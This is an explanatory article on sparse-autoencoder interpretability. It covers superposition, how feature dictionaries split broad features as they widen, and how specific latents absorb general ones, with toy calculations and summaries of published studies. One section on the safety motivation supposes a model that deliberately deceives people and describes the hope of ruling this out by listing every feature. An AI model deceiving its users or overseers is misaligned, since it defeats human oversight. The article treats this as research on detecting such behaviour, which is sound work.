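# Feature splitting, feature absorption and whether a neural network has a definitive list of features

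## Feature dictionaries and the plan to list everything a network represents

Feature splitting and feature absorption can occur when researchers try to list the properties a neural network represents. They usually do this with a learned dictionary, a set of directions from which they can rebuild the network's internal activity using a few entries at a time. In splitting, a larger dictionary has several narrow entries where a smaller one has a single broad entry. In absorption, the entry for a general property fails to activate in some cases where the property is present, because the entry for a more specific property represents it instead. Both effects bear on the open question of whether a network has one definitive list of features or whether the list depends on how researchers look for them. The question matters for AI safety because some researchers have hoped to use such a list to establish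 that a network lacks certain things, such as machinery for deceiving people.

### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and processes each one through a stack of layers. Each layer outputs a vector, a list of numbers called activations, to the next layer. This vector has 4,096 numbers in Qwen3-8B, one of the models for which *Qwen-Scope* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) provides dictionaries.

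The individual numbers are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron (one position in such a vector) that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Combinations of numbers are often easier to interpret. In a well-known result on word vectors, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction in the space stood for gender and another for royalty.

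The linear representation hypothesis generalises from cases like this. If x is the activation vector, the hypothesis holds that

x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ

where each a is a fixed direction belonging to one feature and each z measures how strongly that feature is present in the input. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, give the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title" as an example. It discusses tennis, names two particular players, describes a championship match, is set in England and reports a decisive victory. Each of those properties would have a nonzero z. The z for cats, or for algebraic geometry, would be zero, and so would nearly all the others. That is what sparsity means here: the full stock of features may be enormous, but any one input needs only a handful. The features themselves can be complicated functions of the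 text. Only the last step, from features to activations, has to be linear.

### More features than dimensions

A vector of 4,096 numbers has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plainly represents more properties than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. This works because features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

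Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an example with three features in two dimensions. The features might be "in Arabic", "about tennis" and "is computer code", with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If a text has the Arabic feature at strength 2 and neither of the others, its activation is (2, 0). Taking the dot product of this activation with each direction to read the features back gives 2, −1 and −1. The two negative numbers are interference caused by the overlap between directions. The ReLU function, which is standard in neural networks, replaces them with zero, leaving the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0.

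The readings become inaccurate when features occur together. If Arabic and tennis are both present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the right features appear at half strength. If all three features are present at strength 1, their directions cancel to (0, 0), and no method can distinguish that input from one with none of the features. But if each feature occurs independently on 1% of inputs, two or more occur together on only about 3 inputs in 10,000.

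Networks do learn such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were always present, it stored the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs with opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

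Superposition means that the number of features in a layer can't be inferred from the layer's size, because the number of directions that can be almost at right angles to one another grows exponentially with the dimension of the space. There is also no agreed definition of a feature that would settle the count. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad, since "cat plus car" would qualify alongside "cat" and "car". The second, "any property humans understand", excludes properties that a network has discovered but people have not. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular.

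### The sparse autoencoder

If the directions exist but nobody knows them, one can try to learn them from data. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most common way of doing so. It is a small network that researchers train on activations collected from the large one, and it has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer vector u, most of whose entries are zero:

u = ReLU(Ex + b)

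The decoder then rebuilds the activation from u:

x̂ = Du + c

E and D are matrices, b and c are constant offsets, and training adjusts all four. Each position in u, together with its column of D, is one latent. The column is the latent's direction, and the value in u is how strongly the latent fires on that input. Many papers also call latents "features", although a feature is a property that the network itself represents and a latent is an entry in a trained dictionary. Research on these dictionaries aims to find out whether latents match features.

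Training minimises a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₘ)

The first part is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activation and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds to the loss for every active latent. The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts relative to the error. If λ is 0.2 and a latent points in exactly the right direction for the Arabic text above, exact reconstruction needs a value of 2, but the loss is lowest at 1.9, because going from 1.9 to 2 would increase the penalty more than it would reduce the error. For the same reason, the loss is lowest when a feature with a strength below 0.1 is left out altogether. A higher λ raises this threshold.

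A TopK autoencoder, the kind the Qwen Team used, needs no sparsity penalty because its encoder keeps only the k largest values on each token and sets the rest to zero. Bricken and colleagues avoided stronger mathematical methods for finding sparse descriptions, partly because they worried that these methods might recover information from the activations that the network itself cannot use. An SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the network's own layers.

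None of these losses includes a term for whether the dictionary's features match the network's. Training favours a dictionary that is accurate and sparse, and researchers hope that the true features will give the lowest loss.

### Width, L0 and the other measures

A dictionary's width is the number of latents it has. Its L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser description. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, with the same penalty throughout. The narrowest had 768 latents and the widest had 98,304, a 128-fold increase. L0 rose only slightly between them, from 35.2 to 43.9, while the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14 but remained far from zero.

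The researcher chooses both the width and the sparsity, the latter either directly or through λ. *Qwen-Scope* includes these choices in its file names. Its dictionaries for Qwen3-8B have a width of 64K and come in two versions, with an L0 of 50 or 100. Gemma Scope 2, a public collection for Google's Gemma 3 models, offers a wider range, and *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) uses its dictionaries at widths of 16k and 262k, with target L0 ranges of about 10–20, 30–60 and 60–150. A model's dictionaries all describe the same activity, and nothing in the training procedure ties their width to the number of features in the network. Peng and colleagues, who are optimistic that a true list exists, describe its length as unknown and likely very large.

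To judge whether a latent detects a concept, researchers need independent evidence of where the concept occurs, most simply a set of labelled examples. Recall is the share of the examples containing the concept that make the latent fire. If 1,000 passages are in Arabic and the "Arabic" latent fires on 900 of them, its recall is 0.9. Low recall is easy to overlook because people usually name a latent after the passages where it fires most strongly. Those passages can all be in Arabic even if the latent doesn't fire on hundreds of other Arabic passages.

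A probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled activations to detect one concept chosen in advance. Researchers often use probes to evaluate latents, but a probe can suggest a feature that isn't there or miss one that is. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, points out that if a layer of an image network has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, a probe can find "dog heads" very accurately even if the layer has no dog-head feature yet. Shi and colleagues show that a ReLU can almost perfectly recover two sparse features stored in a single dimension, while the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each, however rare the features are. A linear probe's poor score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is absent.

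Researchers use ablation to test whether a network *uses* what it represents, which neither recall nor a probe shows. They remove a component, for instance by setting a latent to zero, and measure how the output changes. In experiments that Shi and colleagues review, ablating one neuron that detects French text raised the model's error by 8% in a network with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in one with 6.9 billion.

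### The plan to enumerate

The safety argument for a complete list comes from the same 2022 paper that demonstrated superposition. Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never do certain things, such as deliberately deceive. Ordinary testing can't easily provide this, because it measures behaviour only on the inputs that testers thought to try. But a network has a finite number of parts. If researchers could identify every feature, they could make claims that begin "for all features", which the paper describes as having a universal quantifier over the basic units of the network's computation. They could then work towards showing that the network lacks certain circuits, which are groups of features together with the connections through which some of them compute others.

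In a network without superposition, each neuron would be a feature, so listing the features would only require listing the neurons. Superposition prevents this, and Elhage and colleagues used "solution to superposition" to mean any method that makes enumeration possible. They described two basic approaches, building networks without superposition or recovering the feature directions afterwards, and said the two could be combined. Bricken and colleagues later abandoned the first approach and turned to dictionaries, which follow the second. They had trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, but single neurons still responded to several unrelated things because the training objective favoured it.

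The 2022 paper acknowledged that the second route would be hard. Some features are extremely rare. For example, language models know about people with modest public profiles, including several of the paper's authors, who probably appear in fewer than one in a million tokens. A full dictionary might need to be a thousand or more times larger than the layer it describes, and someone would have to choose its size.

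In a footnote to the same passage, Elhage and colleagues wrote that enumerating features would make it easy to say "there is no 'deceptive behavior' feature", but that this is not quite the claim they want. A model that has to represent the world will represent the bad behaviour in it. A network needs some representation of deceit to follow a detective novel or spot a phishing email, so finding one is little evidence that the network deceives anybody. Elhage and colleagues suggested a subtler claim, "all 'deceptive behavior' features do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z", which concerns how the network uses its representations rather than which ones it has. This is harder to establish because it requires an account of the circuits as well as the complete list of features.

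Olah, who co-wrote the paper, restated the plan a year later as a "north star" for the group's research. A complete set of features might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over", and so a way to make claims about all of a model's behaviour. Olah also called the idea vague and highly speculative, and said there was a significant chance it would not work. Smith (2024) objects in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that checking every feature for safety makes sense only if some strong version of the claim that networks are made of features is true. Smith thinks the strong versions are probably false.

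### What a definitive list would have to be

Leask and colleagues state the assumption in a testable form. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there are no rival versions of it), complete (no feature is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones).

A claim that a network lacks some feature depends on all three properties. Without completeness, the dictionary may have missed the feature. Without uniqueness, two researchers could search two equally good lists for the same network, and only one of them might find an entry for deception. Without atomicity, entries can be compounds, so a concept may have no entry of its own and still be present as part of entries with other names.

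Feature splitting casts doubt on whether the list is unique and its entries are atomic, because the entries change with the dictionary width the researcher picked, and an entry that looked basic at one width splits into several at another. Feature absorption makes even a seemingly complete list less useful, because a latent with the right name and direction can fail to activate on inputs where its feature is present.

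## How features split as a dictionary grows

Bricken and colleagues first described feature splitting in 2023, after training dictionaries of several widths on one layer of a small language model. The layer had 512 neurons, and the narrowest dictionary had 512 latents. One of those latents fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary computer data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three for base64, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

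### What the base64 latents tracked

Three latents fired on base64 strings, which at first looked like a fault in the method. Together they fired on roughly the text that the single latent had covered, but none fired on all of it. Two were fairly easy to explain, since one fired mainly on letters and the other mainly on digits. Both raised the probability of much the same next tokens, but the digit latent raised the probability of digits far less. Bricken and colleagues attributed this to how the model's text is split into tokens. Neighbouring digits form a single token, so another digit can't follow a digit token, even in a random string.

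The remaining latent followed no obvious rule, but it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces in a row. Following this clue, Bricken and colleagues decoded the passages that made each latent fire most strongly. The passages for this latent contained stretches of ordinary text (ASCII), unlike those for the letter and digit latents. The model was treating base64 that encodes readable text differently from other base64, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

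This is among the strongest evidence that splitting can uncover a real distinction, because anyone can check the distinction by decoding the strings. Other splits were also visible in the model's predictions. At width 512, a latent for "the" in mathematical prose raised the probability of generic words such as "denominator" and "theorem". At width 16,384, a latent for machine-learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", one for abstract algebra did the same for "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for gravitation and field theory did so for "gauge" and "Lagrangian".

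Sometimes the broad latent was misleading. The narrow dictionaries had many latents that fired on every instance of a single token, such as " P" at the start of a word like "Pattern". This was odd because the model could have learned what usually follows a given token without using this layer. In wider dictionaries, Bricken and colleagues found many " P" latents, each for a different context and with different effects on the output, which the narrow dictionary had combined into one.

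Bricken and colleagues linked latents from dictionaries of different widths when their activations were similar enough. Latents from one width both split and merged to form the latents of the next, so a narrow latent could descend from two broad ones, and the links did not form a simple tree. A larger dictionary may therefore do more than subdivide the latents of a smaller one, since the two can divide the same activations in different ways. Bricken and colleagues nevertheless conjectured that an idealised set of "true features" underlies the dictionaries of every width.

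### What larger dictionaries still lacked

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. A "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary split into two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Larger dictionaries also add new latents. The two larger ones had a group of latents about earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest.

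Even a dictionary of 34 million latents had obvious gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough when asked, and could name dozens of streets in many of them, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. To search for a concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming it and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. They then had the model write a description of each latent and asked a person to judge whether any description was specific to that concept.

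Rare concepts were the most likely to lack a latent. Chemical elements that appear often in the training text almost always had one, while those that seldom appear did not. Templeton and colleagues measured this for elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. A concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of "alive" latents, meaning those that fired at least once on a sample of 10 million tokens. Only about 12 million of the largest dictionary's latents were alive, so its threshold was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive latents, the curves relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having a latent nearly coincided for all three dictionaries.

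By that rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents. The rule is rough. Templeton and colleagues counted mentions by searching for the bare word, which miscounts an element like lead because the word has other meanings. They also trained the dictionaries on text much like the model's own training text, so they couldn't tell whether a concept has to be common in the dictionary's training text or the model's.

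A reconstruction can contain information that has no latent of its own. For example, latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, even if the dictionary had no latent for the city itself. But someone looking through the dictionary's latents for New York City would not find it.

Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in the one layer they studied. They had no estimate of the total and no way of knowing when they had reached it. They said that finding every feature in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training the model had taken.

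The reconstruction error gives another measure of what is missing, and it doesn't obviously shrink to nothing either. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. If d is the width, the share of the variation in activations that the dictionary fails to explain is

0.186 + 2.708 × d^(−0.317)

This gives about 31% at a width of 16,384 and 22% at a width of a million, and it never falls below 18.6%, however wide the dictionary. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the widths anyone measured, and Shi and colleagues caution that it applies to this family of dictionaries and is not a proven limit on every method.

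### Why the training objective favours splitting

A small example shows why a broad latent might disappear even when the network represents the broad feature. Let p and c be perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose p represents "this is base64", and the network adds 0.5c when the token is a letter and subtracts 0.5c when it is a digit. Every base64 input is then either p + 0.5c or p − 0.5c. Most other text has no p in it, so the decoder can't supply p through its constant offset and must use latents.

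A dictionary with one latent, pointing along p, reconstructs both kinds of input as p, missing each by 0.5c, a squared error of 0.25. Two latents pointing along p + 0.5c and p − 0.5c reconstruct both exactly, and only one fires on each base64 input. Keeping the parent latent p and adding two child latents, along c and −c, is also exact, but the parent and one child then have to fire together on each base64 input.

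| Latents in the dictionary | Squared error | L0 on base64 inputs | Sum of latent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |
| Two split latents | 0 | 1 | 1.12 |
| Parent and two children | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

The last column assumes that each latent's direction has length 1, so a split latent needs a value of √1.25, or about 1.12, to reconstruct its input. If λ is 0.2, the loss is 0.45 for the parent alone, 0.22 for the two split latents and 0.30 for the parent with its children. The split latents have the lowest loss whether the penalty is on the number of active latents or on their total strength. The network in this example was constructed with a base64 direction, but the best dictionary has no latent for base64 in general.

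The result depends on letters and digits never occurring on the same token. *HiPACE* (2026) works out a more general case in which several children of one parent can be present at once, with a penalty of λ for each active latent. The child directions are p + αr, where each child has its own r, perpendicular to p and to the other children's r. With k children present, the child latents reconstruct the input exactly, with a total penalty of λk. A parent latent alone has a penalty of only λ but leaves a squared error of α²k. If α is 0.5 and two children are present, the parent alone gives the lower total of penalty and error once λ exceeds 0.5. If only one child is ever present, the parent alone always gives the higher total. A high penalty can therefore preserve a broad latent, but only where its narrower versions occur together, and the detail that separates them is lost.

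In both of these examples the finer distinctions exist in the network, but splitting can also happen when they don't. Makelov and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, generated artificial activations from two round clouds of points, so that the only thing to discover was which cloud a point came from. A dictionary with many randomly chosen latents still had a lower loss than an ideal dictionary with two, and this advantage persists in the limit of infinite data. Shi and colleagues give the details of one comparison, in which the clouds had 100 dimensions and the random dictionary had 1,000 latents. The random dictionary had the lower loss at every penalty up to about 7.

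Makelov and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-2 Small, on sentences where the model must identify which of two people receives something. One property of these sentences, the order in which the names appear, has only two values. Their dictionaries regularly spread this property over ten or more latents, each of which fired on a small set of sentences with no discernible theme. Dictionaries trained with different random seeds and different sentences had latents that were more alike than chance would predict, so overfitting can't be the whole explanation. Makelov and colleagues did not call this a failure, since the two-valued property may not belong to the sparsest description of the activations. Evidence that the latents do different jobs in the network would help settle the question, but Shi and colleagues found no study that provides it.

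A split on its own is weak evidence of finer structure. The base64 case is convincing because of the later decoding test.

### Measuring splits within one dictionary

Finding splits by comparing dictionaries of different widths is laborious and requires matching latents across them. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) devised a measure that needs only one dictionary and labelled examples. They used the first letters of words, which are easy to label, and the public Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model.

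Chanin and colleagues detect splits with a k-sparse probe, which uses only k of the dictionary's latents. To choose them, they first train a probe on all the latents with a penalty that pushes most of its weights towards zero, then keep the k latents with the largest weights. They train a second probe on those k alone and record its F1 score, which combines recall with precision (the share of the probe's positive answers that are correct). Adding a second latent barely changes the score if the first already captures the whole concept, but raises it sharply if the concept has split, because the second latent covers cases that the first misses. They count a split whenever going from k to k + 1 latents raises F1 by more than 0.03.

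In a dictionary of about 16,000 latents with an L0 of 105, the score for the letter L jumped clearly when going from one latent to two, while the score for N hardly changed. One of the two L latents fires on tokens that start with a capital "L" and the other on tokens that start with a lowercase "l". Across the dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, splits were more common at lower L0. That fits the arithmetic above, where the penalty for firing a parent and a child together favors splitting.

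Chanin and colleagues did not regard this kind of split as a problem in itself. Both latents are easy to find, and whether a single "starts with L" latent or a pair is better depends on the purpose. However, the measure finds splits only in concepts that somebody has already named and labelled, so it would have missed the base64 latent for encoded text until somebody thought of that distinction. The threshold of 0.03 is also a judgement, chosen after looking at cases like the letter L, where real splits raised the score by 0.05 to 0.1.

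### Which features an optimal dictionary keeps whole

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) offers a theory of which features survive as a dictionary grows and which split. At a minimum of the loss, no small change to the latents can reduce the loss. Dorrell uses this fact to derive a condition that the latents in an optimal dictionary must meet for any data.

For two latents, the condition is that −cos θ, where θ is the angle between their directions, must lie between the lowest and highest values of z/m − 1 on inputs where the first latent is off. Here z is the strength of the second latent and m is its average strength over all inputs. For example, suppose the first latent is "dog" and the second is "labrador", which fires at strength 1 on 1% of inputs, so that m = 0.01. On the inputs where "dog" is off, z/m − 1 is −1 if "labrador" is off and 99 if it is on.

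If the two latents fired independently, "labrador" would sometimes be on while "dog" was off. The results would run from −1 to 99, and since −cos θ is always between −1 and 1, any angle would be possible. But every labrador is a dog, so "labrador" is off whenever "dog" is off, and the only result is −1. Then cos θ has to be 1, so the two latents point in the same direction and are really one latent. An optimal dictionary therefore can't contain both a general latent that fires for all dogs and a specific one that fires only for labradors.

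One way to meet the condition is splitting, with a latent for each breed and none for dogs in general, since latents that never fire together can meet it. The other is absorption, in which the "dog" latent stays but doesn't fire on labradors. Features survive whole if their ranges don't depend on each other, as might be true of "in Arabic" and "about tennis". Mutually exclusive categories such as "mammal" and "fish" also survive if at least half of all inputs belong to none of them, or if their directions are perpendicular.

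Dorrell tested the condition on a public dictionary for GPT-2 Small. In that dictionary, 3,700 latents fired often enough to test, making about 14 million ordered pairs. No pair broke the condition on the kind of text used in training or on English Wikipedia, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. For example, a latent for French loanwords fired widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" fired. The two latents met the condition on English text but formed a parent and child on French text. A dictionary trained on French would presumably have divided things differently, so the list of latents depends on the choice of text as well as on the width of the dictionary.

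The theory describes only an ideal dictionary, with a penalty on total strength and no requirement that a simple encoder compute the latents. Its conditions are necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary can satisfy all of them and still not be the best one.

In real dictionaries, latents don't always split as the dictionary grows. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compares ordinary autoencoders with ConSDL, a method built on sparse coding, using dictionaries four and sixteen times as wide as the activations they describe. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, a ConSDL latent for plants in the narrower dictionary matched several in the wider one, covering plant species, cultivation and flowers. A standard ReLU autoencoder kept a very similar plant latent in the wider dictionary. In CLIP, a model that relates images to text, ReLU and TopK autoencoders both kept an almost unchanged latent for retrievers,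 with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98 between the two sizes. These are selected examples, and in the CLIP comparison ConSDL's L0 also rose from about 32 to about 128 as the dictionary widened, so width alone may not explain its finer latents. Comparing directions would also miss cases where a latent keeps its direction but fires on fewer inputs.

### Whether the number of latents levels off

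In Dorrell's analysis, splitting doesn't necessarily stop once the dictionary is wide enough to hold every feature on a finite list. Suppose that two latents with different directions fire together on some input. A single new latent pointing in the direction of their combined output could replace them with a smaller total strength, as in the base64 example, where the total was 1.12 instead of 1.5. With unlimited width, this argument applies to every input, and one optimal dictionary has a separate latent for each data point.

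A narrower dictionary can sometimes do equally well. Inputs that lie along the same ray from the decoder's constant offset can share a latent, since they differ only in strength. Inputs close enough to the offset need no latent. Once the remaining error on every input is shorter than half of λ, the penalty in the loss function given earlier, no additional latent can reduce the loss. Splitting therefore ends at a point that depends on the layout of the data and on the penalty, which the researcher sets.

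In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) looked for such an end in networks trained on a task simple enough to limit the number of possible meaningful features. The networks had a layer of 64 neurons and learned three parity problems of four bits each, where the answer depends on whether the number of ones is even or odd. Bereska and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 latents, or half to sixteen times the size of that layer, with penalties from 0.01 to 10.

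They measured the effective number of latents by computing each latent's share of the total activation and taking the exponential of the entropy of those shares. Ten latents with equal shares count as ten, but if one of them accounts for nearly all the activation, the ten count as little more than one. With a penalty of 0.1 or more, this number levelled off as the dictionaries grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising at every width they tried, which they attribute to splitting. A penalty of 10 suppressed the latents altogether.

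The plateau is some evidence that a dictionary can stop at the network's structure instead of dividing it indefinitely. But the effective number gives little weight to rare latents, which weakens this evidence. In one layer of the language model Pythia-70M, about 21,000 latents fired but the effective number was only 5,600. A dictionary could keep gaining rare latents while the effective number barely changed, and the concepts missing from the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet were rare ones. Bereska and colleagues recommend using the measure to compare networks under identical settings, not as a literal count of features. They also say it is uncertain whether researchers are discovering features or creating them when a broad latent splits into specific ones in a wider dictionary.

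## How specific features absorb general ones

In the base64 example, every token was either a letter or a digit, so two narrow latents could replace the general one completely. Few general features can be fully replaced this way. Thousands of words start with S, and a dictionary has separate latents for only some of them, so it keeps a general "starts with S" latent for the rest. That latent can then stop firing on the words that have their own latents, because those latents also supply the "starts with S" direction. Chanin and colleagues named this effect feature absorption and found it in every one of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested.

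### A toy case with one parent and one child

Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data whose true features they knew. They used four perpendicular unit vectors as features and trained a sparse autoencoder with exactly four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. They then made one feature the child of another, so that it occurred only where its parent did. The parent still occurred on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%. The autoencoder again recovered the two unrelated features perfectly but mixed up the parent and the child.

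Let p be the parent's direction and c the child's. Leaving the other two features aside, the input is p in 20% of cases, p + c in 5% and zero in 75%. The intended dictionary has one latent along p and one along c. In the trained dictionary, the second latent points along p + c instead.

| Input | Share of inputs | Intended parent latent | Intended child latent | Parent latent after absorption | Child latent after absorption |
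|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table assumes that each latent's direction has length 1, so the child latent needs a value of √2 to rebuild p + c. Both dictionaries reconstruct every input exactly. The intended dictionary has an expected L0 of 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30, while the absorbed one has 0.25. The expected sum of latent values also falls, from 0.30 to about 0.27. Absorption therefore lowers the loss whether the penalty depends on the number of active latents or on the sum of their values. But the parent latent now fires on only 20 of every 25 inputs that contain the parent feature, so its recall is 80%.

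The encoder and decoder learn different directions for each latent. The parent latent's decoder direction is p, but its encoder direction is p − c. The dot product of p − c with p is 1, and with p + c it is 0, so the parent latent turns off when the child feature is present. The child latent's encoder direction is c, while its decoder direction combines p and c. Comparing only the parent latent's decoder direction with the true feature would show a perfect match. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between encoder and decoder might help to detect absorption, though it can have other causes.

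Their proof that absorption lowers the loss uses a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). The encoder directions are p − δc and c, and the decoder directions are p and c + δp. On an input of p + c, the parent latent has the value 1 − δ and the child latent has the value 1. The reconstruction is

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

which is exact for every δ. The expected sum of the two latents' values is

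0.20 + 0.05 × (2 − δ)

so each increase in δ reduces the penalty and leaves the error at zero. This version exaggerates the saving, because it lets the child latent's decoder direction grow longer than 1. If the length stays at 1, the two values on p + c add up to 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily, from 2 to 1.41. The result holds for any penalty above zero, so a gentler penalty weakens the incentive without removing it.

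The proof compares dictionaries within one family and doesn't show that training must end at full absorption, but two other results make that outcome seem more likely. Dorrell showed that no optimal dictionary contains both a parent latent that fires on every case and a separate latent for its child. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies of concepts produce absorbing patterns at partial minima of the loss. Even careful training can settle at these points, where changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't reduce the loss.

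Leaving the child latent out of the dictionary does not help either. According to Dorrell's analysis, if an optimal dictionary has a "dog" latent but none for labradors, the "dog" latent's direction must include some of the labrador direction. In the toy data, ignoring the penalty and the constant offset, the best single direction would lean about 13 degrees from p towards c. The parent latent would then fire on every case, but its direction would be slightly wrong.

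Absorption also helps TopK autoencoders, which can activate only a limited number of latents, by freeing one for other uses. Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern in a toy TopK dictionary with twelve features and an average of two active latents per input.

### Partial absorption

In the toy case, each feature has the same strength whenever it occurs. If the parent's strength varies, the child latent can't match every input, because its decoder direction contains p and c in a fixed ratio. The parent latent then fires weakly to make up the difference, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. In one of their runs, the parent latent had a value of 1 when the parent occurred alone, but 0.22 when parent and child were both present at full strength. When the parent's strength fell to 0.9 with both present, the latent's value was 0.12, and at 0.75 it was zero.

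Partial absorption also occurs when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the child appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's value on inputs containing both fell from 1 to 0.67. In a separate toy experiment with the same pattern, a penalty four times as high reduced the parent latent's value on those inputs to zero.

Measured recall therefore depends on the threshold for firing. In a partially absorbed case, a latent value of 0.22 counts as a success if the threshold is zero, but as a miss if it is 0.5.

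### The latent that missed "short"

Chanin and colleagues found a clear case of absorption in Gemma 2 2B, in a dictionary for layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S and had an F1 score of 0.81. In a sample prompt with many S words, it fired on all of them except "short". The model could still name that word's first letter, and a probe trained on the activations also classified it correctly. Latent 1085 fired on "short" instead, as well as on variants such as "SHORT".

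On "short", latent 1085 adds roughly as much of the probe's S direction to the reconstruction as latent 6510 typically does. Its cosine similarity with that direction is only 0.12, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly.

To find out whether the model uses this contribution, Chanin and colleagues gave it prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a word whose letter was missing. They measured the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. They added the dictionary's reconstruction error back in so that inserting the dictionary didn't itself change the model's output. They then set each latent to zero, one at a time, on the word "short". Removing latent 1085 cut the measure by more than 6 points, while no other latent changed it by as much as 0.5.

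This alone doesn't show that the S direction was responsible, since latent 1085 also represents other information about the word. Another ablation first removed the part of latent 1085's direction that lay along the S probe. Setting the altered latent to zero then had no significant effect. The model therefore gets the first letter of "short" from the S component of latent 1085.

The network represents that "short" starts with S, so the gap is in the dictionary. The probe's direction came from many different S words, which suggests that the network represents the first letter of "short" in much the same way as it does for other S words.

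Chanin and colleagues also tried to make the model name the wrong letter by switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on the latent for another. This often worked with the best dictionaries, but the edit succeeded completely on some words and had no effect on others. Absorption would produce this pattern, because switching off latent 6510 changes nothing for an S word on which it was already inactive, though other faults in the latents could too.

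### Counting absorbed cases

To measure how common such cases are, Chanin and colleagues defined an absorption rate for each letter. They first identify the letter's main latents with a k-sparse probe, which allows for ordinary splits such as uppercase and lowercase L. They then collect the words that an ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. For each of these words, they estimate the effect of ablating each latent. The word counts as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and an effect at least 1.0 greater than the runner-up's. The rate is

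absorption rate = absorbed words / words the probe classifies correctly

Suppose the probe correctly identifies 1,000 words that start with S, the main latents miss 150 of them, and 60 of those pass the ablation test. The absorption rate is then 6%, although recall on these words is only 85%. The other 90 misses either have another cause or are cases of absorption that the test is too strict to count.

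Chanin and colleagues think the measure probably undercounts absorption. It counts a case only when the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent dominates, so it misses partial absorption and words on which several latents share the parent's direction. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has moved the letter information from the word to the position where it will write the answer, so ablating latents on the word has little effect.

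*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of standard tests for dictionaries, extended the measure to every layer and made it detect partial absorption and cases where several latents absorb a feature. One reason for the changes was that manual inspection had found patterns the original measure missed, which supports the view that it undercounts absorption.

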